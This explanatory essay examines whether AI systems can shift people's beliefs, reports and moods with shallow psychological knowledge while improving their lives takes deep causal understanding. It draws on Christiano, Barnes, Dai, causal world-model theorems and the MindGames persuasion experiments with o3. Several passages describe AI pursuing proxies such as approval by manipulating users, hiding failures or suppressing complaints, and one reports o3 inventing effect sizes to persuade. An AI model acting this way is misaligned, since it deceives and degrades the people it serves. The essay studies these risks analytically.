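# Does Manipulating People's Mental States Take Less Knowledge Than Improving Them?

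## What separates changing a mental state from improving one?

The asymmetry between manipulating and improving mental states is the conjecture that a shallow grasp of psychology is enough to shift what people believe, say or feel, while making their lives better in a lasting way takes a deep understanding of what causes their troubles. If this is right, an artificial intelligence (AI) that aims at agreement or high ratings could be very good at getting them, while an equally intelligent one that aims at people's wellbeing would keep failing because it doesn't know enough.

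Suppose two AI assistants talk to the same user, who has felt low for most of the past year. The first assistant's objective is to get her to say she is satisfied at the end of a conversation. The second's is to make her life better over the next year. The first could joke with her, agree with her, fix the small problem she came with, or just pick a good moment to ask. What the second should do is much less obvious, because it depends on why she is low, and she may not know why herself.

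### What can move while a life stays the same

The first assistant's objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, such as a rating, a stated belief or a mood score. Proxy-directed pursuit means choosing actions for their effect on the proxy, whatever happens to the thing it stands for, while benign pursuit means choosing them for their effect on the person's lasting wellbeing. "Benign" describes only the aim, so an assistant in benign pursuit can still do damage through ignorance.

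A belief is something the user takes to be true. Suppose an assistant convinces her in October that her job is safe, and her employer lets her go in March. The assistant changed her belief without changing her prospects. A report is what she says or ticks on a form, and it can change even when her beliefs and feelings don't. She may tick "satisfied" to be polite or to close the window. A mood is how she feels for the time being. A joke may lift it, but the effect may be gone by morning.

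A person's wellbeing is how well her life goes for her. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines it as what is good for someone in itself, unlike wealth, which is good only as a means to something else. One can assess wellbeing at a moment or over a whole life, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, and it differs from the short-lived feeling people mean when they tell a friend she looks happy today.

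A user's rating of an assistant and the assistant's effect on her welfare can move in opposite directions. If an assistant persuades her to see a dentist or add up her debts, she may rate it lower that evening but be better off months later.

Feeling good may be part of wellbeing and not just a sign of it. If so, the joke did improve her life for a few minutes, though it didn't change how her year went.

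### Philosophers dispute the target

How much a good mood contributes to wellbeing depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers disagree about that. The standard way to classify theories of wellbeing comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences she thought most valuable, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing that she was plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. Anyone who agrees has to accept that a person can have all the beliefs and feelings she would wish for while her life goes less well than it could. Hedonists have replies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says hedonism shouldn't be dismissed because of this one case.

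Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. On the machine she never writes the novel, so her desire to write it goes unmet. Economists adopted this view partly because pleasure is hard to measure, while people's choices can be observed. So the appeal of a measurable stand-in has had some influence on the theory of wellbeing itself.

The simplest desire theories say that a life is better if more of its desires are fulfilled. Parfit imagined a free, unlimited supply of a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for it every morning, and quite severe suffering if the desire goes unmet. On these theories, taking up the drug is an improvement. An AI assistant could likewise improve a user's life by making her crave a daily chat and then chatting with her daily. Some desire theorists avoid this result by giving priority to her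 desires about her life as a whole. This doesn't resolve the case of an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of the other lives open to him. He gets what he wants, but he might have been better off as a gardener. A further revision counts only the desires he would have if he knew all the facts.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they fulfil. Critics call this élitist because it implies that something can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want it. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, in which these things benefit a person only if that person also enjoys or wants them. Others reject the division of theories into pleasure, desire and objective list, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well-Being* offers a broader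 classification.

Satisfaction with life as a whole is an awkward case because some philosophers have built a theory of wellbeing on it, and many psychologists seem to assume something similar. On such a theory, an honest answer to "how satisfied are you with your life?" comes close to measuring wellbeing itself, whereas an answer to "are you satisfied with this conversation?" doesn't come close on any theory.

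The dispute makes the second assistant's goal harder to specify, but the comparison is still possible. Theorists who disagree about why something is good for people can agree that it is. Under nearly any of these views, relief from a long depression would count as an improvement, because it means less pain, most sufferers want it, and it makes friendship and work easier. Cases like this are the best tests of the asymmetry because the result doesn't depend on the choice of theory.

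### Persuasion need not harm

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any deliberate change of someone's beliefs, attitudes or choices through communication, by fair or unfair means. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use the words in much the same way, but concede that there may be no sharp boundary between the two. For example, a speaker who states only true facts but picks the ones that suit her case falls somewhere between rational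 persuasion and manipulation.

The word "deliberate" is hard to apply to software because researchers disagree about whether large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have intentions at all. Jones and Bergen describe one way around this, which is to define intent by a system's behaviour or training. Under that definition, a system can count as intending to change people's minds if its training rewarded it for doing so.

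Philosophers have not settled what manipulation is either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys accounts that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each faces counterexamples. A definition that requires manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging and guilt trips, since the target usually knows what is going on, and one that requires a trick may exclude peer pressure. Some philosophers conclude that no definition will cover all the cases. As a working definition, manipulation here means influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, though its boundaries are unclear.

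Whether influence is honest and whether it does any good are separate questions. People pay for persuasion in coaching and weight management. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. Honest persuasion can do harm if, for example, someone with good reasons persuades you to give a child a nutritious meal and neither of you knows the child is allergic to it. Manipulation can also help. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her.

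The conjectured asymmetry is between changing a mental state, by any means and with any result, and improving a life. It therefore doesn't depend on anyone being wicked.

### Knowing that a joke works and knowing why she is low

Most people know that a joke tends to cheer others up. Very few could explain why, and they don't need to. Shallow psychological knowledge is knowing which inputs tend to be followed by which responses, without knowing the reason. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon could use that finding with no theory of why the wording matters.

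Marketers collect such knowledge in bulk through A/B testing. They show two versions of a slogan to different groups and keep the one that gets more clicks, without having to ask how it affected its readers. Jones and Bergen point out that developers could quickly tune language models in the same way, using clicks, user sentiment or agreement in conversation as the score.

The user may be depressed because she sleeps four hours a night, lost touch with her friends when she changed jobs, has an illness that no doctor has found, or reads every setback as proof that she is worthless. Each explanation implies that something different would help her, and her laughing at a joke on Tuesday doesn't show which is true. Someone who could tell these explanations apart, and could predict the effects of a change of job or a course of treatment, would have deep causal understanding, which is a model of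 what produces a mental state that is good enough to predict the effects of new interventions in new conditions. New conditions are the real test of this understanding, because someone who has only told jokes over lunch can't tell from that how one would be received at a funeral.

El-Sayed and colleagues use "psychological mechanisms" to mean the processes that people invoke to explain mental and behavioural phenomena. Deep understanding is knowledge of these mechanisms that also yields correct predictions. It comes in degrees, and the definitions don't tie it to the second assistant. The dispute is over whether improving her year requires deep understanding.

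### Why the same planner might serve one goal well and another badly

Many people would expect the two assistants to do equally well because they picture an intelligent agent as a planner plus an objective. The planner predicts what would follow from each course of action π, and the objective gives each outcome a score U. The agent then picks the π that maximizes E[U | π, K], the expected score given that course of action and what the agent knows, K.

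On this view, goals are interchangeable. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong observes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the designers of such an agent could give it any objective, and it would still plan, analyse data and compute expected results in the same way. He adds that many designs, including neural networks, have no separate component for the objective, and he gives other arguments for those designs.

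Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a highly intelligent agent could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

The agent may still succeed at some goals more than others. Swapping U changes neither the planner nor K, but K can cover one subject much better than another. An agent that knows which remarks draw a "yes, thanks" can make good estimates for the first objective. If it has no idea what would lift a year-long depression, its estimates for the second are guesses, and even a flawless search won't make them more accurate. Such an agent is knowledge-limited, meaning that it reasons and plans perfectly well but is held back by how little it knows about the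 goal's subject matter, at least until it can find out more.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis* that goal-directed agents are "as tractable as their goals", so some goals can be harder to achieve than others. He imagines aliens who offer people a fortune for every paperclip. An agent that simply preferred paperclips could work out anything people could work out for the money, and its only difficulty would be making the paperclips. Other goals are intractable, such as his example of getting a cryptographic hash of the state of the universe to come out as zero as often as possible. Improving a life is far more tractable than that, but it may still be harder than getting a "yes", and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has offered examples of why it might be.

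Manipulating people's mental states could take less knowledge than improving them without making the orthogonality thesis false. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates two claims that readers easily confuse, that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible and that all such pairings are about equally likely. The asymmetry casts doubt on a third claim, that an agent would be equally competent at every goal.

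Armstrong argues that a designer can attach a reward signal to any measurable goal, but he leaves aside the problem of how to measure it. The assistant can check "she says she is satisfied" at the end of every chat, but "her life went better this year" is much harder to measure, because the result comes late and philosophers dispute what would count. So if the second assistant did worse, the cause might be poor feedback rather than missing knowledge.

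### What makes a comparison fair

The comparison between the two assistants at the start was unfair. One needed only a single answer at the end of one conversation, while the other needed a whole year to go well, and most effects are easier to produce for five minutes than for twelve months. A fair comparison keeps the agent, resources and required duration of change the same and varies only the objective.

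Using the same agent rules out the possibility that one assistant was just a better planner. Resources include computing power, time with the user, what each assistant knows at the start, and what it can do besides talk, such as pay her rent or book her a doctor's appointment.

Duration is the easiest condition to overlook, and it can change the answer. Over one evening, the first assistant has to get her to say she is satisfied and the second has to make her evening better. A joke might do both. Over a year, the first has to keep her saying she is satisfied whenever anyone asks, even in weeks when she hasn't opened the app, and the second has to make her year better.

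## Why might changing minds need less knowledge than improving lives?

The assistant seeking approval might do better even if both assistants get a full year. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) makes this argument about machine learning in general, using the example of a voter. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to find actions that lead to a vote for Alice. Christiano thinks trial and error can't do the same for someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, given the kind of society he hopes to live in, because that person would have to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

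### The argument in steps

Christiano didn't number his premises. With the implicit steps filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Trial and error, or a search through a predictive model, is a powerful way to reach any goal that one can measure easily over a short time.
2. Whether someone now believes, says or does a particular thing is easy to measure, and the answer comes quickly.
3. So an agent can get good at changing what people believe, say or do without understanding why its methods work.
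4. Whether someone has judged well or is living well is hard to measure, and the answer comes slowly.
5. So an agent that wants to help with these things has to understand why its actions would have good results.
6. Understanding of that kind takes more knowledge than a list of methods that work.
7. Therefore changing minds takes less knowledge than improving lives.

The last two steps go further than Christiano did. He concluded that easily measured goals are already much easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones, and that machine learning will widen the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies.

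Christiano gave five pairs of goals, with the easily measured one first: persuading someone versus helping them find out what's true; reducing their feeling of uncertainty versus increasing their knowledge; improving their reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life; reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime; and increasing their wealth on paper versus increasing their real control over resources. The crime and wealth pairs aren't about mental states. A police force can reduce reported crimes by making them tedious to report, without understanding what causes crime. So Christiano's contrast is between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are harder to measure, and it applies outside psychology too.

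Steps 2 and 4 are the weak ones. We can easily check whether Bob agrees today, but we would have to wait to learn whether he still agrees in four years. Some improvements also show quick results. Someone whose dentist has just fixed a toothache can tell by the evening. The argument therefore depends on how soon and how clearly we can see the results of pursuing a goal, which only partly matches the division between manipulating people and helping them.

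Step 5 is more plausible than it may look. Christiano accepts that a helper still needs data, but thinks the helper must understand the subject to know what to learn from that data. Suppose the user with the year-long low mood feels better in June. The cause might be the assistant's advice, a kinder new manager, or longer evenings. An assistant that can't tell which of these helped won't know what to do for the next person, even though it knows this user feels better.

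### Persuasion is easy to train for and hard to guard against

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point about training AI systems. Persuasion suits machine learning because each attempt is short and developers can collect a lot of feedback. They can start by imitating skilled human persuaders and use the attitude a person expresses during the conversation as an early score. Barnes expects training a system to persuade to be much easier than training one to act in the world over days or years, even if developers scored persuasion by what the person thinks several days later. Developers can train a model to persuade just by asking people whether it persuaded them, but to train one to explain correctly, they need experts to check the explanation.

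Barnes is less sure that persuasion will be powerful. She found no clear examples of easy ways to influence people at scale, and she offers an evolutionary reason to expect few. If strangers could easily talk people into important changes of behaviour, those people would have done badly. She thinks long relationships with AI companions or assistants are a more likely route, because friends and partners probably influence people much more than adverts do. But relying on long relationships removes some of persuasion's advantage over improving lives. In the optimistic future she sketches, AI propaganda has little effect partly because long-term opinion change is difficult to optimise and the data are hard to get.

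Wei Dai has argued that attack is easier than defence in contests over human values. An AI trying to instil a value in someone has a clear test of success, which is whether the person accepts it or acts on it. An AI trying to protect that person has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. It could block all her contact with the outside world, but this would also stop her from learning anything that might improve her values.

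Dai adds that AIs with simple goals have an advantage in such a contest over AIs serving people with complex values and a lot of moral uncertainty. People who are sure of their values can tell their AIs to block every argument against those values, but people who think they may be wrong want to hear the good arguments and don't know in advance which those are. This makes them easier to influence and their AIs' job harder.

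Only part of this asymmetry concerns knowledge. If two AIs knew exactly the same psychology, the one with the simple goal would still have the easier task because it could recognise success. Dai's worry about well-meaning AIs is closer to the conjecture. While trying to find out what people most want, an AI could find arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong, and accidentally damage people's values. One reply is that people can check their gut reactions against explicit reasoning. Dai accepts that this often protects people from each other, but doubts that it would protect them against a much stronger search.

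### Would people notice?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, written as the 2010s ended, raises three objections to Christiano's argument without claiming that any is decisive.

The historical objection is that people have coped with powerful methods for pursuing measurable goals before. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve linear optimisation problems, and later used it to plan his diet. The computer's answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. On this view, people try a new tool on everything, notice where its answers don't account for what they care about, and stop using it there.

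Commenters replied that Christiano's scenario applies once AI runs most of the economy, which has never happened, and that the old algorithms only gave recommendations. Dantzig could reject the vinegar his program recommended before drinking any, but an autonomous system may act before anyone checks. A system that changes beliefs might also change the belief that would have led someone to complain. Christiano expects something like this in politics, where legislation designed to seem to solve problems ends up making people less able to perceive them.

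Another objection in the critique is that there was no particular evidence of the predicted failure, even though so much machine learning was already in use. Commenters replied by citing social media and unfair classifiers, since fairness is hard to measure. One quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who claims that an algorithm optimized for clicks will change its users to make them more predictable. The same passage includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's reply that Facebook had stopped doing this some time before. Barnes thinks the effects of persuasion on social media are probably exaggerated. So the examples show that the failure is possible, but they are poor evidence that it was common.

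In the comments under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman doubted that such a world would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to make better-aligned AI and to reverse things like click-driven manipulation. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe. Both points concern whether people would put up with the results, and neither contradicts the claim that measurable goals are easier.

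The remaining objection is that ease of measurement is only one of several limits on machine learning. Machine learning also does better with huge datasets than with small ones, and the critique lists causality among deep learning's apparent weaknesses. One commenter answered that deep learning would probably overcome the other limits, and that the difficulty of doing what people mean rather than what they measure was the most likely to remain. But measurement, data and causality could each explain why persuasion is easier for an AI, and they have different implications. Better measurement would fix slow and noisy feedback, but it might not be enough if helping people depends on a more complicated web of causes than persuading them does.

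### The feedback explanation

The following example is illustrative, with effect sizes chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Researchers want to know whether a new message works better than the usual one, so they divide people at random into two equal groups, or arms, and give each arm one of the messages. They express the effect as d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individuals ordinarily differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with the conventional 5% threshold for significance, each arm needs about

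n ≈ 16/d²

people. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

Suppose one message raises agreement with a claim by 0.5 standard deviations and another raises wellbeing by 0.05. Testing the first takes 16/0.5² = 64 people per arm, while testing the second takes 16/0.05² = 6,400. The effect is ten times smaller, but the trial has to be a hundred times larger because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Comparing ten new messages against one shared control group would take 704 people for the large effect and 70,400 for the small one, before allowing for the extra false positives from testing ten messages at once.

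Wellbeing may also take longer to measure than agreement. If agreement can be measured after fifteen minutes and wellbeing only after two weeks, a researcher could run about 1,340 persuasion trials back to back in the time it takes to get one wellbeing result.

A company with millions of users could enrol all 12,800 people for the wellbeing trial on the same morning, so the sample size might not delay the trial at all, but the company would still have to wait a fortnight for the result. This wait matters when each new message builds on the results of the last trial. In a year, the persuasion team could go through about 35,000 rounds of testing and revision, compared with 26 for the wellbeing team.

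An agent that began with no knowledge of wellbeing or belief would learn what produces agreement much faster than what improves wellbeing, but this doesn't imply that wellbeing takes more understanding. The sample-size formula is the same whatever the aim. If a message has to change what people believe two weeks later, and only 0.05 standard deviations of the effect remain by then, the persuasion team also needs 6,400 people per arm and two weeks. If a painkiller reduces pain by 0.5 standard deviations within fifteen minutes, 64 people per arm are enough to show it.

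Whether real persuasion effects are large and real wellbeing effects small is a matter for the trials in later sections.

### Early indicators, and how they fail

If slow feedback is the problem, an obvious remedy is to measure something sooner. Medical researchers use the term "surrogate" for an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome.

Suppose, again for illustration, that how well people sleep tonight is a good surrogate for their wellbeing in two weeks. If a message improved sleep by 0.5 standard deviations, the wellbeing team could detect the effect by the next morning with 64 people per arm. It could run fourteen rounds in two weeks and would need no more people than the persuasion team. The persuasion team's speed advantage would fall from about 1,340 to 1 to 96 to 1. With a surrogate that could be measured within fifteen minutes, the speed advantage would disappear.

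A measurement can predict an outcome very well and still be a bad guide to changing it. People who sleep well may also have a better two weeks because both depend on having little to worry about. If so, a sedative would lengthen a worried person's sleep without reducing their worries.

A surrogate can also fail when the effect it tracks is real but incomplete. In a simple linear model, the message's total effect on wellbeing is

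a × b + c

where a is its effect on sleep, b is the effect of sleep on wellbeing, and c is its effect by every other route. Say a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, so the route through sleep adds 0.05. Now suppose the assistant got the user to bed earlier by persuading her to drop an evening class, which was where she saw her friends, and that this makes c equal to −0.08. Her sleep has improved a lot, but the total effect on her wellbeing is −0.03. Anyone who watched only her sleep would count the message as a success.

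Searching hard for high scores makes both problems worse. A few sensible pieces of advice may affect sleep and wellbeing together, but a search through thousands of messages will favour whichever ones raise the score most, including those that work in unexpected ways. If the score is what the user reports, the winning message may be one that makes her embarrassed to admit she slept badly. Christiano describes the same thing happening to a police force that tries to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. At first it may do this by making people safer, but he suggests that it eventually does so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

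Researchers can check a surrogate by running long trials that measure both sleep and wellbeing, to see whether messages that improve one also improve the other. They may have to wait for such a trial only once for each kind of message. For a new kind of message, they have to judge whether the link will still hold, which depends on why it held before. That judgement requires deep causal understanding, as defined earlier. An approval-seeking assistant doesn't face this problem over a single conversation, because the answer it measures is its goal.

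### The causal explanation

The other possible explanation is that improving lives requires knowing more about what causes what. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that performs well across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

They represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An arrow might run from "works nights" to "sleeps badly", and another from "sleeps badly" to "feels low". The agent sees some of the variables, makes a decision, and receives a score U. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected score falls below that of the best possible policy.

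Richens and Everitt then change the environment by intervening on its variables. A local intervention changes one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or increasing it by a fixed amount. A mixture applies different interventions with different probabilities. In almost all decision tasks of the type they study, if the agent's regret stays below δ under all such mixtures, someone can approximately reconstruct the network knowing only what the agent would do in each case. The errors in the reconstructed probabilities approach zero as δ does, and are proportional to δ when it is small.

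A simple example shows how someone could learn about causes from decisions alone. An adviser must say whether a patient's low mood comes from lack of sleep or from loneliness, and she scores a point if she is right. Let p be the share of patients for whom the cause is lack of sleep. If p is above one half, her best answer for a patient she knows nothing about is "sleep". Now suppose someone cures the sleep problem in a randomly chosen fraction q of patients, so that loneliness is the right answer for them, and tells her so. The share with a sleep problem falls to (1 − q)p, and she should switch to "loneliness" once this drops below one half. If she switches when q reaches one third, an observer can infer that (2/3)p = 1/2, so p is 0.75. The proof of the theorem extends this idea, using the mixtures at which the best decision changes to work out the arrows and probabilities of the whole network.

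Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward, where the patients have all had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She can't try random decisions on them, so to keep making good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need a similarly accurate model of these effects.

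The theorem has several assumptions, and some of them matter a lot for the comparison between assistants.

The agent has to do well under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, which is far more than anyone asks of a real assistant. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles a smaller range of changes to still have some causal knowledge, but less. So an agent should need a deeper understanding when it has to handle more varied conditions.

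The theorem also requires the best decision to depend on the environment. If one action is best whatever happens, an agent can take it every time and needs no model. For example, if flattery got a "yes" from everyone in every mood, the approval-seeking assistant could be perfectly robust without a model. The same would be true of a wellbeing assistant if some piece of advice helped everyone in all circumstances. Whether such actions are more common for winning approval than for improving lives is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

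Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows what has changed and must act well straight away, without retraining. This connects the two explanations, because quick feedback can partly replace causal understanding, at least where mistakes do little harm. An agent that gets feedback every fifteen minutes can learn which actions work in an unfamiliar situation by making a few mistakes, so it may never need to know why those actions work. If feedback takes a year, the agent has to predict the effects of its actions before it sees them.

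The original theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a doctor's diagnosis, so it leaves out persuasion and help, which both work by changing the person. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions do change their environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that must learn the structure of their environment from experience, so any model they have must be in their memory. An assistant is often in this position, since it may have to infer from a few short replies that the user has lost her job.

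Saying that an agent has "learned a causal model" means only that the information is present in how the agent would behave. The agent need not reason about causes explicitly or be able to explain them. Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, which researchers found hadn't improved their understanding of the underlying biochemistry. Richens and Everitt argue that people could in principle extract an understandable model from any controller that was robust enough.

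### Manipulation that has to last

The theorem applies whether or not U is good for anyone. U could measure a person's wellbeing, or it could equal one whenever she says she is satisfied. An agent that could get her to say she is satisfied under a wide range of changes would need a causal model of whatever affects her answer.

Over a year, she might lose her job, start a new medicine, or hear from a friend that the assistant flatters everyone. To keep her satisfied through these events, the assistant would have to predict how each one would affect what she believes and says. Her answers probably also depend on how her life is actually going. If so, the assistant has to model many of the same causes that the wellbeing assistant needs to know about, plus whatever could make her answer differ from the truth.

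The length of a goal matters in a similar way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that pursue sequences of subgoals, where the agent must reach each one before moving to the next. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. If an agent can handle all goals of up to n steps, and always succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, then its behaviour determines each P to within

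√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent that does as well as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can manage goals of 51 steps, and at most 0.01 if it can manage goals of 5,001 steps. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one must manage goals of 101 steps for the error to be at most 0.1. So even a rather unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

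The result is different for an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent is optimal, its behaviour puts no useful limit on the probabilities. For example, to get a "yes" right now, an assistant only has to know which remark is most likely to produce one, not how likely that is or what the user will do afterwards. Knowing only which remark to choose is very close to shallow psychological knowledge.

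These results apply to an idealised world in which the agent sees everything relevant, the probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. Human lives aren't like that, and n counts steps rather than days, so we can't use the results to calculate how much psychology an assistant needs to know for a year-long goal. The results do support the idea that long-term goals need better models than immediate ones, for manipulation as much as for help.

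If so, the knowledge an agent needs depends mainly on how long its effect has to last and how many changes it has to survive. Helping people takes more knowledge only if it usually requires effects that last longer or survive more changes. That seems plausible, since a person who wants a better life usually wants it to stay better after she changes jobs, while a salesman may only need a customer to sign once.

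A manipulator may also be able to reduce what it needs to know by limiting what can change. If it keeps the user away from a friend who would have warned her, it doesn't need to know how she would have responded. Russell's claim about social media is a version of this, because a more predictable user takes less knowledge to please. A helper can sometimes do the same by honest means, since someone with steady work and a secure home is likely to have fewer sudden changes to predict.

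Christiano predicts that investors who want to use their profits to affect the world will end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. An adviser might convince an investor of this once with only a good story and a few photographs. But to keep him convinced for ten years, while he reads the news and visits the places he paid to improve, his advisers would need to understand a great deal about him or control most of what he saw.

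## Can an AI persuade people without modelling their minds?

Persuading someone in one short conversation may take very little understanding of that person. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a persuasion game called MindGames, comparing human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. o3 did no better than chance against a target it could persuade only by finding out what the target knew and wanted. Against people, it did at least as well as the human persuaders.

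### Predicting Sally and persuading Sally

Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of mental states such as beliefs and desires. In the best-known test, Sally puts her marble in a basket, and someone moves the marble to a box while she isn't looking. A child who predicts that Sally will look in the basket may have understood that she has a false belief, or may just be following a rule of thumb that doesn't involve beliefs, that people look for things where they last saw them.

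Moore and colleagues call a stock of rules like this an associative theory of mind. It connects cues to behaviour, so it is a form of shallow psychological knowledge. A causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of what people do. Planning theory of mind means using a causal model during an interaction to plan how to change someone's mental states and so her behaviour. For example, if you want a friend to go vegan, you might find out whether she cares more about animals or about time in the kitchen, imagine how she would react to each argument, and pick one.

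Most tests of language models resemble the Sally story, so a model might pass them with good associations. Ordinary persuasion experiments have a similar weakness, because a well-rehearsed argument can work on people the persuader knows nothing about.

### A game in which telling everything loses

In MindGames a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. One scenario is about AI policy, and each proposal may raise, lower or not affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. That makes nine facts. The persuader sees all nine and the target sees five.

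In the paper's example, with scores added here for illustration, the persuader wants proposal A. The target likes safety, speed and trust, so a proposal gains a point for each one it raises and loses a point for each one it lowers. Based on the five facts the target can see, C has one point and A and B have none, so the target initially chooses C. The four facts it can't see are that A speeds up development, that C reduces safety, and that B both speeds up development and increases trust.

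If the persuader discloses the facts about A and C, A has one point, the others have none, and the target switches to A. If the persuader also discloses the two facts about B, B has two points and the target chooses B. Disclosing information about A alone also fails, because A then only ties with C, and the target in the first experiment keeps its earlier choice in a tie.

The facts the persuader should disclose depend on what the target values. If the target disliked fast development, hearing that A speeds up development would make A less appealing to it. In the Revealed condition, the persuader can see the target's values and which facts the target has. In the Hidden condition, the persuader has to ask about them or work them out.

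The target in the first experiment was a bot that always chose the best proposal given its values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully and believed whatever facts it heard, but it volunteered nothing and charm had no effect on it. A persuader who disclosed n facts at random, with repeats, would win with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance that both useful ones then come up. The probability peaks at 7.5%, when n = 6. Moore and colleagues set the chance baseline at 10% in the first experiment and 7.5% in the others.

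In this game, manipulating takes more knowledge than helping, the opposite of what was conjectured. An adviser who wanted the bot to end up with its own best proposal could disclose all nine facts without asking it anything, whereas steering it to A requires knowing its values. But helping is this easy only because the bot knows what it wants and reasons perfectly, and because the game supplies a complete list of facts, which someone trying to help the user with the year-long low mood doesn't have.

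### How o3 and people did

Moore and colleagues used three targets: the bot, people playing a role with assigned values, and people choosing by their own values. The table gives success rates, the average number of questions per game about what the target knew or valued, and the average number of facts disclosed.

| Target and condition | o3's success | Human persuaders' success | o3: questions, facts | Humans: questions, facts |
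|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot, Hidden | 6% | 29% | 4.7, 5.3 | 6.1, 2.5 |
| Bot, Revealed | 65% | 22% | 3.3, 4.0 | 3.4, 2.4 |
| Assigned values, Hidden | 51% | 34% | 0.4, 4.4 | 1.6, 1.9 |
| Assigned values, Revealed | 66% | 35% | 2.2, 3.7 | 1.4, 1.7 |
| Own values, Hidden | 43% | 37% | 0.6, 5.1 | 1.3, 2.6 |
| Own values, Revealed | 94% | 54% | 1.1, 4.9 | 1.3, 1.8 |

Each persuader played about 200 games per condition against the bot. In the Hidden condition, o3 disclosed twice as many facts as people did and asked fewer questions. In one game that it lost, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust, both of which the bot disliked. It didn't learn this until its fourth message, or the bot's view of safety until its sixth. It then claimed that the proposals' effects on safety were about three times as large as their other effects, although effects in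 the game have no sizes.

When the game showed the bot's values and knowledge, o3 won 65% of the time and people did no better than before. So o3 was very good at working out which facts to disclose once it had that information. People were worse at this but better at getting the information.

The human results against the bot come from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which tested o3's predecessor, o1-preview. That model won 78% of Revealed games. In Hidden games it was not significantly better than chance, though the paper's comparisons imply different success rates, from 10% to 20%. The two studies therefore found similar patterns in two different models, but they share one set of human players. Those players' results varied widely, with some winning all five of their games and others winning none.

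### Why people were easier to persuade

In the second experiment, people took the bot's place. Moore and colleagues assigned them values and paid them a dollar for each game in which they made the best choice by those values. In Hidden, o3 won 51% of games and human persuaders won 34%. Both results were far above chance, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. o3 asked fewer than one question every two games in Hidden and more in Revealed, where it already had the answers, so it doesn't seem to have based its questions on what it didn't know.

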